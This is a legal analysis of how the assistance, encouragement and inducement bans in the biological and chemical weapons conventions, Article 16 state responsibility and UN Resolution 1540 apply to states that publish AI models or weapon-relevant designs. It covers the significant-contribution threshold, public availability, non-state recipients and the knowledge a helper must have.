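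Ordinary scientific exchange does not count as assistance. Switzerland told the nuclear ban negotiators that the clause would not cover peaceful nuclear research, exchanges of scientific information for peaceful purposes, or work on protection against chemical and biological attack. The ICRC agrees, provided that participants in the exchange do not knowingly make a significant contribution to a prohibited activity.

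Whether a state can assist by doing nothing is more disputed. The ICRC reads "in any way" as covering omissions as well as acts, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor would include omissions even without those words. The traditional view is that Article 16 covers only positive acts, although Moynihan notes in *Aiding and Assisting* (2016) that some scholars question this. Casey-Maslen also warns that "assist" does not mean "permit", and that a state must keep its own promises but need not impose disarmament on other states.

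These views are easier to reconcile when the state controls the source of the help. If a government laboratory learns that a foreign weapons programme is relying on a file in its public archive and leaves the file up, its inaction continues help it is already giving, and the ICRC's reading fits well. A government that merely fails to stop a private company from posting a similar file is closer to permitting than assisting, so its inaction falls more naturally under each treaty's separate duty to prevent breaches by private actors.

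### Help that leads to no weapon

Under Article 16, a state is responsible for complicity only if the state it helped goes on to commit the wrongful act. But the ICRC reads the treaty clause as a separate obligation, which a state can breach even if the prohibited activity never takes place. On that reading, a ministry that sends a production method to a weapons programme has breached the CWC even if a fire destroys the plant before work begins.

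The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor adds that the activity a state assists must be under way or close in time, and cannot be "only a theoretical possibility". When a government laboratory posts a model publicly, someone might one day use it for a weapon, but that possibility is theoretical, as it is for many useful things. It is no longer theoretical if the laboratory knows of an active weapons programme that is waiting for such a model. The CWC does not state this limit, and the Monitor infers it from the requirement that help be significant. Without some such limit, however, almost any teaching of chemistry or microbiology could be a breach.

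The treaty bans are also wider than Article 16 because the BWC and the CWC expressly prohibit encouragement. Moynihan explains that mere encouragement or moral support is not "aid or assistance" under Article 16, but a state accused under either treaty of encouraging a weapons programme cannot use that general rule as a defence.

### Narrower readings under the landmine treaty

Several governments wanted the clause to cover much less. When Australia ratified the landmine treaty in 1999, it declared that it would take "assist" to mean "actual and direct physical participation" in a prohibited activity, according to the Dutch government's online treaty record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. This excluded indirect support, such as guarding the personnel of a state outside the treaty during prohibited activities. Australia took "encourage" to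 mean an actual request to commit a prohibited act, and "induce" to mean making threats or offering incentives to obtain one.

If the same definitions applied to the CWC, almost no software or publication could count as assistance, because a person who sends a design does not physically take part in making the chemical. Even private tutoring for a weapons programme's chemists might not count, unless the tutor worked with them in the lab.

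The United Kingdom (2003) told a meeting of landmine treaty members that it had a "broad interpretation" of assistance. Its list of unacceptable acts included planning the use of mines with others, training others to use them, agreeing to rules of engagement that allowed their use, asking states outside the treaty to use them, and providing security or transport for them. It said that letting mines cross British territory would also be assistance, but it did not count mines that stayed aboard foreign naval ships in the waters of a British dependent territory.

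Britain and Australia disagreed about whether guarding can be assistance. Britain's examples of planning and training are more useful for models and designs, because neither requires the helper to touch a weapon. A state that writes a foreign army a course on making a nerve agent is doing something very like training. Releasing a general chemistry model to the public is much less like training, because the state has no particular trainee and isn't teaching how to make a particular weapon.

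Canada, the Czech Republic, Poland, and Serbia and Montenegro made a narrower declaration, that merely taking part in joint operations with forces outside the landmine treaty is not "by itself" assistance, which leaves open what further act would be. Zimbabwe thought the term should not be applied too liberally, while Brazil wanted it interpreted as broadly as possible. The ICRC reports that most of the treaty's members favour a broad reading, but their open disagreement means there is no agreed interpretation of the term under the landmine treaty, let alone under the CWC.

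Under the Australian reading, the ban on assistance would also add very little, because a state that takes a direct physical part in producing chemical weapons is already producing them, which another part of Article I forbids. Both the BWC and the CWC ban assistance "in any way", and the negotiators of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty seem to have thought that phrase makes a difference. According to Casey-Maslen, they left it out because some NATO members wanted to remain free to plan operations jointly with the United States.

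### The significant contribution test

A ban on helping "in any way" needs a limit, or it would cover a company that supplies electricity to the whole district around a weapons plant. The ICRC bases that limit on causation, so help counts only if it contributes significantly to the prohibited activity, or would do so in the normal course of events. The help need not be essential or direct, but a remote or minimal contribution does not count. Conduct counts as encouragement or inducement only if it makes the activity significantly more attractive to the person who would carry it out.

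The negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty did not discuss this test, and the clause does not mention it. The ICRC takes it largely from the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 16. Moynihan points out that the commentary is not quite consistent. One passage requires help to have "contributed significantly" to the wrongful act, while a later one says the help "may have contributed only to a minor degree". She thinks the stricter wording should prevail, partly because the Commission repeated it in 2011 in its work on international organisations. The test in a 1978 draft of the commentary was whether the help made the wrongful act "materially easier". That test is more practical but still leaves the threshold vague.

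Two of Moynihan's examples show roughly what counts as a significant contribution. A state that lets another refuel its aircraft on the way to an unlawful attack contributes significantly, because without the stop the target would be much harder to reach. A state that gives foreign police ten jeeps for traffic duty probably does not, even if the gift frees older jeeps for use in human rights abuses elsewhere. But if the donor knew that the police would divert resources this way, that knowledge would itself suggest a link between the gift and the abuses.

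A general-purpose AI model is usually more like the jeeps, because it may save a weapons programme's staff time on translation and ordinary programming, as it does for any office. A model trained on a programme's failed experiments to work out what went wrong is more like the airbase.

Haataja's discussion of software vulnerabilities is a closer comparison, because the help consists of information. If one state tells another about a single unknown flaw, and the second state builds an attack around it, the tip may be a significant contribution. If the attack uses many flaws and other tools, the same tip may be merely incidental. How significant the information is therefore depends on the project that receives it. A published design may add nothing to an experienced programme that has already solved the problem, but may give a less advanced one the step it was missing. The test is therefore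 hard to apply to open releases, whose recipients differ widely and are mostly unknown.

### Information already available elsewhere

Publishers and model developers often argue that they add little because the same information is already in libraries or online. The Commission's commentary seems to support this argument only as a limit on compensation. Under the commentary, an assisting state does not have to compensate for the wrongful act itself if that act "would clearly have occurred in any event". The assistance can still be wrongful, which fits the Commission's view that help can count without being essential.

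A supplier of precursor chemicals therefore cannot excuse itself by arguing that another company would have filled the order, because the programme used this supplier's chemicals and they played a large part in what it made. The argument is stronger for information, because a programme that already has a paper gains nothing from a second copy. A ministry that emails a foreign laboratory an article the laboratory could find in five minutes makes the work only trivially easier, which looks like a minimal contribution.

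The difficult cases involve public information that is hard to use. A production method may be scattered across forty papers in several languages, with mistakes that only a specialist would notice. A state that collects the papers, corrects them and answers a recipient's questions supplies expertise that the papers alone do not, even if every fact in its answers is already public. An AI model can do similar work. The fair comparison is therefore between what the recipient could achieve with this help and what it could achieve with the other sources realistically available to it. Researchers call the difference uplift and have tried to measure it for AI.

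Lawyers could still disagree about how much weight to give this comparison. One approach is to assess the part the help played in the weapon, so that a method the programme followed from start to finish counts as significant even if the programme could have found it elsewhere. The other is to assess the difference the help made. The Commission's view that help need not be essential supports the first approach, while the phrase "materially easier" supports the second. The second is more convincing for truly public information. Under the first, a state could breach the CWC by handing over a textbook the recipient already owned, if the recipient used the new copy.

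Whether a file counts as public also depends on when it is posted. If hundreds of websites already carry it, it is public for a state that posts it again. The first publisher cannot rely on copies that exist only because of its own release. It would have to show that similar information was already available, or that anyone who wanted the file could easily have produced it.

### Help that stops at a design

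The BWC and the CWC treat some design work differently, because only the CWC's assistance ban covers development. If a ministry's chemists design a new nerve agent for a foreign army's weapons programme, they help that army develop a chemical weapon, even if nobody makes the compound. The same chemists could lawfully help design an antidote, because the CWC permits work for protective purposes.

Article III of the BWC mentions only help to "manufacture or otherwise acquire", a phrase it shares with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and leaves out "develop". The words "otherwise acquire" do not make up for the omission, because a state that receives a genetic sequence has not yet acquired the agent. The nuclear ban treaty lists developing, producing and manufacturing as separate activities, which is some evidence that the BWC's drafters left out "develop" on purpose. But its negotiators were working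 45 years later, and they listed both "produce" and "manufacture", which suggests that they cared more about leaving nothing out than about giving each verb a separate meaning.

Article III can still cover a design if the design contributes to manufacture. Suppose a ministry designs a modified virus for a neighbouring state that has a laboratory ready to build it for a weapons programme. Manufacture would normally follow, and the design would contribute a great deal to it. On the ICRC's reading, the ministry has breached the ban even if the neighbour later abandons the plan. If the neighbour instead has no suitable laboratory and only wants to know whether such a virus is possible, manufacture is a distant prospect. The ministry then has a respectable defence, because Article III omits the word "develop". That defence weakens as the design gets closer to something a laboratory could order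 and assemble.

Other rules leave less room for this defence than Article III alone does. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical covers toxins. A state that helps another design a toxin weapon can therefore breach the CWC even if Article III of the BWC does not apply. The gap mainly concerns infectious agents such as bacteria and viruses.

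Even for those agents, Article 16 may apply when both states belong to the BWC. The recipient breaches Article I if it develops a biological weapon, so a state that knowingly helps it may be complicit in that breach. Moynihan notes that the International Court of Justice has recognised Article 16 as customary law. Article 16 is harder to satisfy than the treaty ban because the recipient must actually commit the breach. The recipient must also be bound by the same obligation as the helper, so helping a state outside the BWC might not qualify.

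A state that does most of the design work may also breach Article I itself. Moynihan observes that a helper can become jointly responsible for the wrongful act if its contribution is large enough. Haataja cites an example from the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, in which one state's attack could not happen without a unique decryption tool supplied by another. By analogy, if a ministry's scientists design a pathogen from beginning to end for a neighbour's weapons programme, they are more naturally described as developing a weapon than as helping someone else to develop one.

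The gap therefore matters most when a State Party gives a government outside the BWC limited help with an early pathogen design. Such cases are probably rare, since most states have joined the treaty, but AI tools make early design work easier to share than it was in 1972.

### Advertising a dangerous ability

Some AI developers publish tests of how far their models could help with biological or chemical weapons. If a government laboratory did the same, it would be telling potential users what its model can do, which might count as encouraging them.

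Taken by itself, the ICRC's test might suggest that reporting a model's ability to solve a difficult step in weapon design counts as encouragement, because the report could make a weapons programme more attractive to a government that had thought the task beyond it. But a public health agency's warning could have the same effect. In ordinary speech, encouraging someone means trying to persuade them, and a laboratory that reports a danger so that others can guard against it is not doing that. Australia's narrower definition, which requires an actual request, would exclude the report even more clearly.

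Promotional language is a harder case because whether it encourages a prohibited use can depend on its audience. Suppose a state laboratory advertises that its new model designs toxins better than any human chemist. An advertisement for drug companies, which study toxins for medical reasons, does not urge anyone to make a weapon. But if the laboratory sends the same advertisement to the procurement office of a foreign chemical weapons programme, it is promoting the model for a prohibited use. The contra manual was likewise addressed to people who were already fighting, and it gave them instructions.

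A public notice with no particular audience would normally count as encouragement only if its wording favoured weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor treats a state's written endorsement of nuclear weapons as encouragement that continues until the state clearly withdraws it. By the same reasoning, a government web page that praised a model as a cheap route to a biological deterrent could be encouragement for as long as it stayed online, even if nobody downloaded the model.

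## Whether helping non-state groups is covered

A model or a design is probably not a listed item, so only the assistance ban in BWC Article III is likely to apply to it. That ban's wording, unlike the transfer ban's, leaves out private groups.

### The gap in the BWC

The BWC prohibits a State Party from assisting states, groups of states and international organizations. None of these terms includes a terrorist group. In treaty law an international organization is normally made up of governments, so al-Qaeda does not qualify merely because it has members in many countries. Nor does a group become a state by calling itself one, as Islamic State did. "Any State" does include states that never joined the BWC.

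The gap probably came from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article I was the model for the clause. That article bans nuclear powers from transferring weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but bans them from assisting only "any non-nuclear-weapon State". This made sense in 1968, when hardly anyone imagined a private group building a nuclear bomb. The BWC's negotiators kept the structure, and it is hard to believe that they meant to leave governments free to train terrorists. But they had thought about who belonged on the list, since they added groups of states and international organizations but not non-state groups.

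Other rules fill part of the gap in Article III. Article IV requires each State Party to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government that coaches a group on its own territory therefore breaches Article IV, however Article III is interpreted. If the weapon is a toxin, the CWC also applies. The general rule on complicity does not apply, because it concerns help to another state. None of these rules covers a government that gives a private group abroad know-how about a bacterium or a virus.

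A state that posts a model for everyone to download makes it available to foreign armies as well as to terrorists, so it cannot argue that it helped only recipients outside the treaty's list. The gap would matter more after an incident if investigators could trace the model to a terrorist cell but not to any government's weapons programme, because the state that posted it could then say that nobody on the list had received its help.

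### What the review conferences agreed

The BWC's members have addressed who counts as a recipient under Article III at most of their review conferences. At the second, in 1986, they affirmed that the article is "sufficiently comprehensive to cover any recipient whatsoever", and they expressly included recipients at the sub-national level, meaning below the level of the state, which covers armed groups, companies and individuals. A 2006 background paper by the United Nations secretariat traces the wording to that conference and lists no agreed understanding of Article III from the first conference, in 1980.

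The parties repeated the sentence, with trivial changes, in 1991, 1996, 2006, 2011 and 2016. The 2016 declaration is the latest they have agreed on. In 2022 a committee reviewed the treaty article by article over eleven meetings without reaching consensus, and a draft declaration failed on the last day, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). This failure did not withdraw the earlier wording, since the parties never agreed to drop or replace it.

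The sentence raises two questions, and the easier one is whether it amounts to an agreement on what Article III means. It is an interpretive statement because it describes the scope of an existing provision and does not recommend that governments do anything. Delegates adopted it by consensus and kept it for thirty years. Sims (2011), in *A simple treaty, a complex fulfillment*, describes a body of "extended understandings, definitions, and procedures" that the first six conferences gradually built up. The sentence has a good claim to be an agreement under the International Law Commission's test, which looks for agreement in substance and ignores the form.

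One objection is that specialists often call the commitments in these declarations politically binding, which suggests that breaking them has diplomatic consequences but no legal ones. That label suits the recommendations better than the interpretations, because an agreed interpretation works through the treaty, which is legally binding. Incomplete attendance is a harder objection to answer, since the 2022 conference drew 137 delegations and more than forty parties stayed away. A party that never came to a conference has accepted the sentence only by silence, though after three decades without a recorded protest, that silence is fairly good evidence of acceptance. The secretariat's paper does not settle the question, because it states that including or omitting an understanding implies no judgement about its validity and that the declarations remain the authoritative texts.

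Even a genuine agreement of this kind would not be conclusive. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take it into account together with the treaty's words and context, and the assistance ban lists three kinds of recipient. An agreement that added a fourth would come close to an amendment, for which Article XI of the BWC sets a separate procedure.

### Transfers only, or assistance too

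Whether the assistance ban covers help to private groups depends largely on what the delegates agreed to. They may have extended the ban to these groups, or they may only have confirmed that the transfer ban covers them, which was already clear from the treaty's text.

The wider reading starts from the fact that the delegates' sentence is about Article III as a whole. In ordinary speech, someone who receives training is a recipient of help. If the delegates meant only the transfer ban, they were just repeating its words, "any recipient whatsoever", and lawyers dislike readings that make a sentence redundant. "Sufficiently comprehensive" also sounds like a response to a concern that the article was too narrow. The preamble's aim of excluding the use of biological agents as weapons "completely" makes no exception for terrorists.

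The drafting history, however, suggests that the sentence about sub-national recipients concerns transfers rather than assistance. Just before that sentence, the 1991 declaration welcomes statements by new members that they had transferred nothing to "any recipient whatsoever" and had not assisted "any State, group of States or international organizations". The drafters had just used both phrases, and they repeated the one for transfers.

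They did the same in 1996, twenty months after the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. By then they knew that a private group could make such a weapon. The BWC States Parties' *Final Document* (1996) contains a new paragraph asking governments to consider how to stop individuals and subnational groups from acquiring agents and toxins. But the paragraph refers to acquiring them "through transfers" and does not mention teaching. It also mentions possible guidelines on the "transfer" of agents, materials and technology to any recipient.

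Specialists outside government took a similar approach. Pearson (1998), in *Article III*, looked for international schemes that might help implement the article. He examined three, all dealing with goods that cross a border: a system under which countries can refuse imports of banned pesticides and industrial chemicals, proposed rules for shipping genetically modified organisms, and the notification of exports to Iraq.

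In late 2001, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States, the chair of the drafting committee circulated a declaration on the last morning of the Fifth Review Conference. The conference then broke up, and the parties never adopted the text. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002) reproduces it but warns that it is not an official document. In its version of the familiar sentence, Article III covers "transfer to any recipient whatsoever", and the added word "transfer" favours the narrow reading. Yet a later paragraph would have required that any recipient be prevented from acquiring "information that would assist" the development or production of biological weapons, and another would have barred terrorist groups from receiving relevant "materials and capabilities".

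Both sides can use this draft, because it shows that some delegates regarded information for terrorists as a matter for Article III but thought new sentences were needed to say so. The conference collapsed, so those sentences have no standing as an agreement. When the parties next agreed on a declaration, in 2006, they returned to the old wording without the word "transfer" or the paragraphs on information and capabilities. They followed it immediately with a call for export controls on transfers.

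On balance, the narrow reading is better supported. The sub-national sentence confirms that a state may not give biological weapons to a private group, but it only modestly supports the view that a state may not teach the group to make them. The BWC therefore does not clearly forbid such help. Even so, a government that published a pathogen design could not safely rely on the distinction between giving weapons and teaching, because other parties could legitimately argue for the wider reading and defending help to terrorists would be very damaging politically. If they reached consensus, the parties could settle the matter in 2027 by declaring that Article III covers both transfers and assistance to any recipient.

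### "Anyone" in the CWC

The CWC, completed twenty years after the BWC, avoids the problem by forbidding a State Party to assist "anyone". The word covers states inside and outside the treaty, armed groups, firms and individuals.

The clause covers help towards an "activity prohibited to a State Party". The usual reading, which India's national authority for the treaty shares, is that this phrase identifies a kind of activity, whoever carries it out, so helping a terrorist group with that activity can be a breach. A literal-minded reader might conclude that it cannot, because a terrorist group is not a State Party and so the treaty does not prohibit it from doing anything.

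Two features of the treaty make that answer very hard to rebut. Article VII requires governments to prohibit "natural and legal persons" from undertaking any "activity prohibited to a State Party". The phrase there applies expressly to people and companies, and it would be meaningless if only a State Party could carry out such an activity. The literal reading would also exempt help to governments that have not joined the CWC, such as North Korea's, because the treaty does not bind them either. The ban on assistance would then cover only help to fellow members and miss the most obvious danger.

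Governments have not seriously disputed that helping non-state groups is covered. Those that wanted a narrow reading of the landmine treaty's identical clause argued about what "assist" means. They were worried about joint operations with forces outside that treaty, and would have had no reason to worry if the clause did not cover help to outsiders.

It remains unclear whether the bans cover private conduct that looks nothing like what states do. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her under the American statute that implements the CWC. The US Supreme Court set her conviction aside. Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that the countries that ratified the treaty had any interest in such an assault, while Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered it. The case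 is weak evidence of what the treaty means, because the majority was interpreting an American law in light of American federalism. But it does suggest that a court might hesitate to treat every poisoning as an activity prohibited to a State Party. A court would not have the same hesitation about a lone individual preparing a chemical attack on a crowd.

The phrase also means that a State Party may help private recipients do what the treaty lets it do itself. For example, it may help a relief organisation develop antidotes and detectors. Because the treaty bans States Parties from using tear gas as a method of warfare, they may not help a militia use it that way, although police may lawfully use tear gas against rioters.

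### What Resolution 1540 adds

The UN Security Council dealt with private groups directly in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The first paragraph forbids all states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that are trying to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to develop, make, obtain, hold, move or hand over such weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the decision binds every UN member, including Israel, which had neither signed nor joined the BWC when it attended the treaty's 2022 conference as an observer.

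For know-how about pathogens, paragraph 1 of Security Council Resolution 1540 closes most of the gap in Article III of the BWC. It bars states from giving "any form of support" without listing the forms, so the wording fits a training course or a software tool as well as money. The paragraph also mentions development, which the BWC's assistance ban omits. A ministry that designed a virus for a terrorist group abroad would therefore violate the resolution even if the group never began laboratory work.

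The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A person's employer is therefore not decisive. A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, confessed in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. If he did so without his government's authority, as Pakistan maintained, he was a non-state actor under this definition even though he had worked for the state.

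The word "lawful" is hard to apply when a company makes weapons under a government contract. The more natural test is whether the company had valid authority under its own state's law. If it did, the first paragraph does not cover support for it. One could argue instead that no BWC member can lawfully authorise a biological weapon, so its contractor is always a non-state actor, but the same reasoning would turn the member's own soldiers under orders into non-state actors, which would defeat the purpose of the definition. Even where the first paragraph does not apply, the treaties do, because helping a contractor build a weapon for a government is a way of helping that government. Both assistance bans apply to help given "in any way", even if the contractor's conduct is not attributable to the government.

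A second limit, which matters more for open releases, is that the resolution forbids support only to actors "that attempt to" obtain or use these weapons. If someone downloads a model from a state in March and first thinks of a weapon in June, they were not attempting anything when the state supplied the file. If the state learns of the attempt and keeps the file online, that looks more like support, at least if the person still needs the file. The Council did not define "support" or "attempt", or say what a government has to know to breach the ban.

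The fifth paragraph of Resolution 1540 rules out any interpretation that would conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the BWC and the CWC. A state that trained a terrorist group in growing a virus would thus violate a Security Council decision without necessarily breaching Article III of the BWC. The BWC parties' 2006 declaration, which the Seventh Review Conference reprinted, fits this reading. The parties described Resolution 1540 as consistent with the BWC and as placing obligations on all states. They put that passage under Article IV, the duty to control private conduct, rather than under Article III.

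A committee of the Council collects governments' reports on what they have done. Enforcement is political, because the committee cannot judge violations and a permanent member can veto any sanctions. The resolution's other main requirement is that states pass laws against private weapons work and control related materials. This requirement has had more practical effect than the ban on state support.

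The table shows whether the rule covers each of four possible recipients who download a file that a state has posted, assuming that the file counts as help and that the state knew enough to be responsible.

| Downloader | BWC assistance ban | CWC assistance ban | Resolution 1540, first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign army | Covered, whether or not its state has joined the BWC | Covered | Not covered, because the army acts under a state's authority |
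| Terrorist group | Doubtful: not on the list, and the sub-national declarations probably concern transfers | Covered | Covered if the group is attempting to obtain or use a weapon |
| Lone individual | Doubtful, for the same reasons | Covered, with some doubt about ordinary crimes that happen to involve a toxic chemical | Covered on the same condition as a group |
| Company acting for a state | Covered, as help to the state behind it | Covered | Probably not covered if the state validly authorised the work |

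## What the helper must know

A state that posts a model usually knows very little about the people who download it, so whether it has breached an assistance ban may depend on how much a helper must know. Neither the BWC nor the CWC states a knowledge requirement, but one is probably implied, because both treaties define the forbidden weapons partly by their holder's purpose. For example, a ministry that approves the sale of a fermenter cannot tell from the machine whether the buyer will make vaccines or weapons. If knowledge were irrelevant, the ministry could breach the BWC no matter how carefully it checked the buyer.

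Governments and lawyers have argued about the same point in other rules on assistance. Suppose a ministry sends toxin-design software to a foreign laboratory, which uses it to develop a weapon. The possible standards, from the hardest to prove to the easiest, are:

- Purpose: the ministry sent the software in order to help make the weapon. The United States asked for a narrow intent requirement in Article 16, the general rule on complicity, according to Moynihan. Sweden proposed the word "intentionally" for the nuclear ban treaty.
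- Knowledge that the result will follow: the ministry was practically certain that the laboratory would use the software for a weapon, even if it only wanted the money. The ICRC accepts this standard, and reports that most authorities on Article 16 do too.
- Wilful blindness: the ministry had credible evidence of weapons work and deliberately avoided confirming it. Moynihan treats this as equivalent to knowledge.
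- Awareness of a risk: the ministry knew that weapons work was possible and sent the software anyway. Few scholars defend this as a general rule, but some treaties use it. A related standard asks what the ministry *should* have known. The Netherlands proposed that for Article 16, without success.
- No mental element: the ministry is responsible whatever it knew. Article 41 of the International Law Commission's articles comes close to this. It forbids states to help maintain the results of certain very serious breaches, and does not mention knowledge, because the Commission thought a state could hardly fail to notice such a breach. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, objects that a state may know of the breach without knowing that its own aid is helping to maintain it.

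### Article 16 and its commentary

Most of the legal argument concerns Article 16, whose official commentary is stricter than its text. Under the text, a state is responsible if it helps another "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the help "with a view to facilitating" that act. A state that sells ammunition for profit, knowing that the buyer will fire it at civilians, meets the condition in the text but perhaps not the one in the commentary.

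Scholars who consider knowledge sufficient give the text priority, partly because the Commission examined the commentary less closely. They also point out that governments almost never admit to wanting a crime, so a strict intent requirement would be nearly impossible to meet. Milanovic describes another of their arguments, that an official who knowingly helps with an atrocity can be guilty of complicity under customary international criminal law, so it would be odd if the official's state escaped responsibility for the same help.

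Nolte and Aust (2009), in *Equivocal Helpers*, defend the stricter view that the helper must have a wrongful intent. They imagine a state that regularly gives development aid to another state, which spends some of it on suppressing a minority. The donor may know this, but does not give the money for that purpose. They fear that a broader rule would discourage ordinary cooperation, and they think the main actor alone should bear responsibility when it is uncertain whether that actor is breaking the law. They make an exception for obvious wrongs. A state that keeps exporting military equipment to a government that is plainly using it against ethnic minorities cannot excuse itself by saying it never wanted this.

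The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because lawyers use "intent" in more than one sense. Moynihan thinks Article 16 requires intent, but she borrows a definition from the statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. Under that definition, people intend a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who blows up an aircraft to kill one passenger also intends the other passengers' deaths. By the same logic, a state that is practically certain its help will serve an unlawful act intends to assist that act, whatever its motive. Haataja finds that most scholars who require intent take a similarly flexible approach.

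Milanovic calls the choice between knowledge and intent a false dilemma. He would hold a state responsible if it acted with purpose, with practical certainty or with wilful blindness. In his view, a state that acts with the purpose of helping need not be certain that the wrongful act will happen. A government that opens its airspace to help an ally invade a neighbour is responsible if the invasion happens, even if it had thought that the neighbour might give in first.

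Even practical certainty is a matter of degree, since nobody can strictly know what another person will do. Milanovic asks whether a helper who is 95 percent sure has knowledge, and whether 90 or 75 percent would be enough. He doubts that anyone can draw a clear line, and suspects that judges require less certainty from the helper when the wrong is graver. If so, they would probably accept a relatively low degree of certainty as knowledge when a state is accused of helping with a biological weapon.

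Scholars also disagree about whether the helper must know that the act is illegal or only the facts that make it so. According to Moynihan, most say the helper must know of a specific illegality. Haataja notes that this requirement makes it harder to hold a state responsible for helping with a cyber operation, because governments dispute which operations are unlawful. A state that helped with a nerve agent for use in war could hardly claim that the law was unclear. A state could more plausibly say that it misunderstood the facts, since a foreign laboratory that grows a dangerous pathogen may be developing either a vaccine or a weapon.

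Wilful blindness limits that excuse. Moynihan defines it as a deliberate effort to avoid knowledge in the face of credible evidence. A state cannot safely ignore court judgments or reports from fact-finding commissions or independent monitors on the ground, but it does not have to respond to every published allegation. Article 16 also imposes no general duty to investigate. A ministry that never thought to check a customer may be careless without being wilfully blind, but one that cancelled its check after a credible warning, so that it could later deny knowledge, is in a much worse position.

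### The Bosnian Genocide case

The International Court of Justice considered the question in 2007, in a genocide case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought against Serbia. One issue was whether Serbia was complicit in the July 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces, which Serbia had supplied, carried out the killings. These forces were not a state, so Article 16 did not apply directly, but the Court used it by analogy to interpret the Genocide Convention's rule on complicity.

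The Court held that a helper is not complicit in genocide unless "at the least" it acted knowingly, and in particular knew of the killers' specific intent, which makes a killing genocide. Serbia's aid had helped the forces that carried out the massacre. But the Court found no complicity, because the evidence did not show that the authorities in Belgrade were clearly aware that genocide was taking place or about to begin, especially as the perpetrators had decided on it only shortly beforehand.

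The Court never decided whether the helper must also have intent, because Serbia did not meet even the knowledge condition. Nolte and Aust think the judgment's words "at the least" imply that something more than knowledge is normally necessary. *State Responsibility for Arms Transfers* (Zwijsen, Kanetake and Ryngaert, 2020) cites a later paragraph that refers to "full knowledge of the facts", which suggests that knowledge is enough. The judgment gives each reading some support, but not enough to settle the question.

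The Court was clearer on risk. It found that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide, which arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Serbia had kept supplying a particular army despite such a risk, and the Court still did not call this complicity. Milanovic thinks the duty to prevent made it easier for the Court to reject complicity, since Serbia would still be held responsible for failing to prevent genocide.

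The BWC offers less of a fallback. The Court applied the duty to prevent genocide to events outside Serbia's borders, but a state's duty under Article IV of the BWC extends only as far as its jurisdiction or control. If a state knowingly takes a serious risk by sending a pathogen design to a laboratory abroad, Article IV may not apply to what the laboratory does with it. A court that wanted to hold the state responsible would then have more reason to read a risk standard into the assistance ban itself.

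### Why the treaty bans may have a different standard

Under the Commission's commentary, the mental element of a rule about helping depends on the particular obligation and the purpose of the treaty that contains it, with no presumption in favour of any standard. The Commission did not intend Article 16 to set the mental element for every such rule. This approach applies to the assistance bans in the BWC and the CWC.

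The treaty bans on assistance also differ from Article 16 in that, on the ICRC's reading, a state can breach them even if no prohibited activity follows. This affects what a helper could know. If a ministry helps with a chemical weapon that nobody ever makes, there may be no completed wrong whose circumstances it could have known, and it could have known at most what the recipient was planning.

Article 16 also has to work for all of international law, so a risk-based standard that might be reasonable for torture would also apply to a state that shared information with a partner in a trade dispute. Milanovic therefore thinks that risk-based responsibility belongs in rules written for particular subjects, where states can decide how much caution the danger justifies. The assistance bans cover only weapons that nearly every state has renounced, so a demanding standard would interfere much less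 with ordinary cooperation. It would still affect biology and chemistry, where knowledge useful for weapons is often useful in medicine too.

States have written stricter rules elsewhere. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons, and an exporter can breach it even if the buyer never misuses them. Zwijsen and colleagues explain that an early draft banned transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" genocide and other grave crimes. Several delegations and the ICRC objected that purpose would be too hard to prove. The final text bans a transfer if the exporter knows, when it authorises the export, that the buyer would use the arms for such crimes. Another article requires exporters to assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the export if that risk is "overriding". The Convention against Torture forbids states from sending a person to a country if there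 are "substantial grounds for believing" that the person would be in danger of torture there.

These examples can also support a more lenient reading of the BWC and the CWC. They show that negotiators can write a risk standard when they want one, and neither treaty's assistance ban contains one. The Genocide Convention did not define the mental element of complicity either, and the Court used Article 16 to supply one. A future court might do the same for the CWC, so Article 16 is a sensible place to start. But the court would have to explain why Article 16's standard suits a ban that covers help to "anyone".

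### The negotiating record of the nuclear ban treaty

The best evidence of what governments think this clause requires comes from the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, which uses the CWC's wording. The ICRC reviewed the recordings and written proposals. Brazil suggested a separate ban on "knowingly" allowing nuclear weapons to pass through a state's territory. Austria replied that the ban on assistance already covered this, and asked, "what else is assistance, than knowingly to allow transit?" South Africa likewise saw no need for a separate ban on financing, because a state that "knowingly" financed prohibited activities would already be in breach.

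Sweden wanted to insert "intentionally" before "assist, encourage or induce", but other states did not accept the change, and the conference adopted the clause without it. The ICRC concludes that most negotiators did not want to limit the clause to intentional help. That inference is reasonable, but some delegations may instead have thought the word unnecessary or been reluctant to alter a formula they had copied from older treaties.

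Austria later described the clause more narrowly. In a May 2018 email, Thomas Hajnoczi, who headed the foreign ministry's disarmament department, wrote that it refers to measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" prohibited activities. This sounds like a purpose requirement, which a state that allowed transit only to please an ally might not meet. Politics may have influenced the change more than legal theory, since Austria was also explaining that a state could join the treaty and remain in a military alliance with nuclear powers. The email came after the conference and gave one government's view, so it has less weight than the vanished Swedish amendment.

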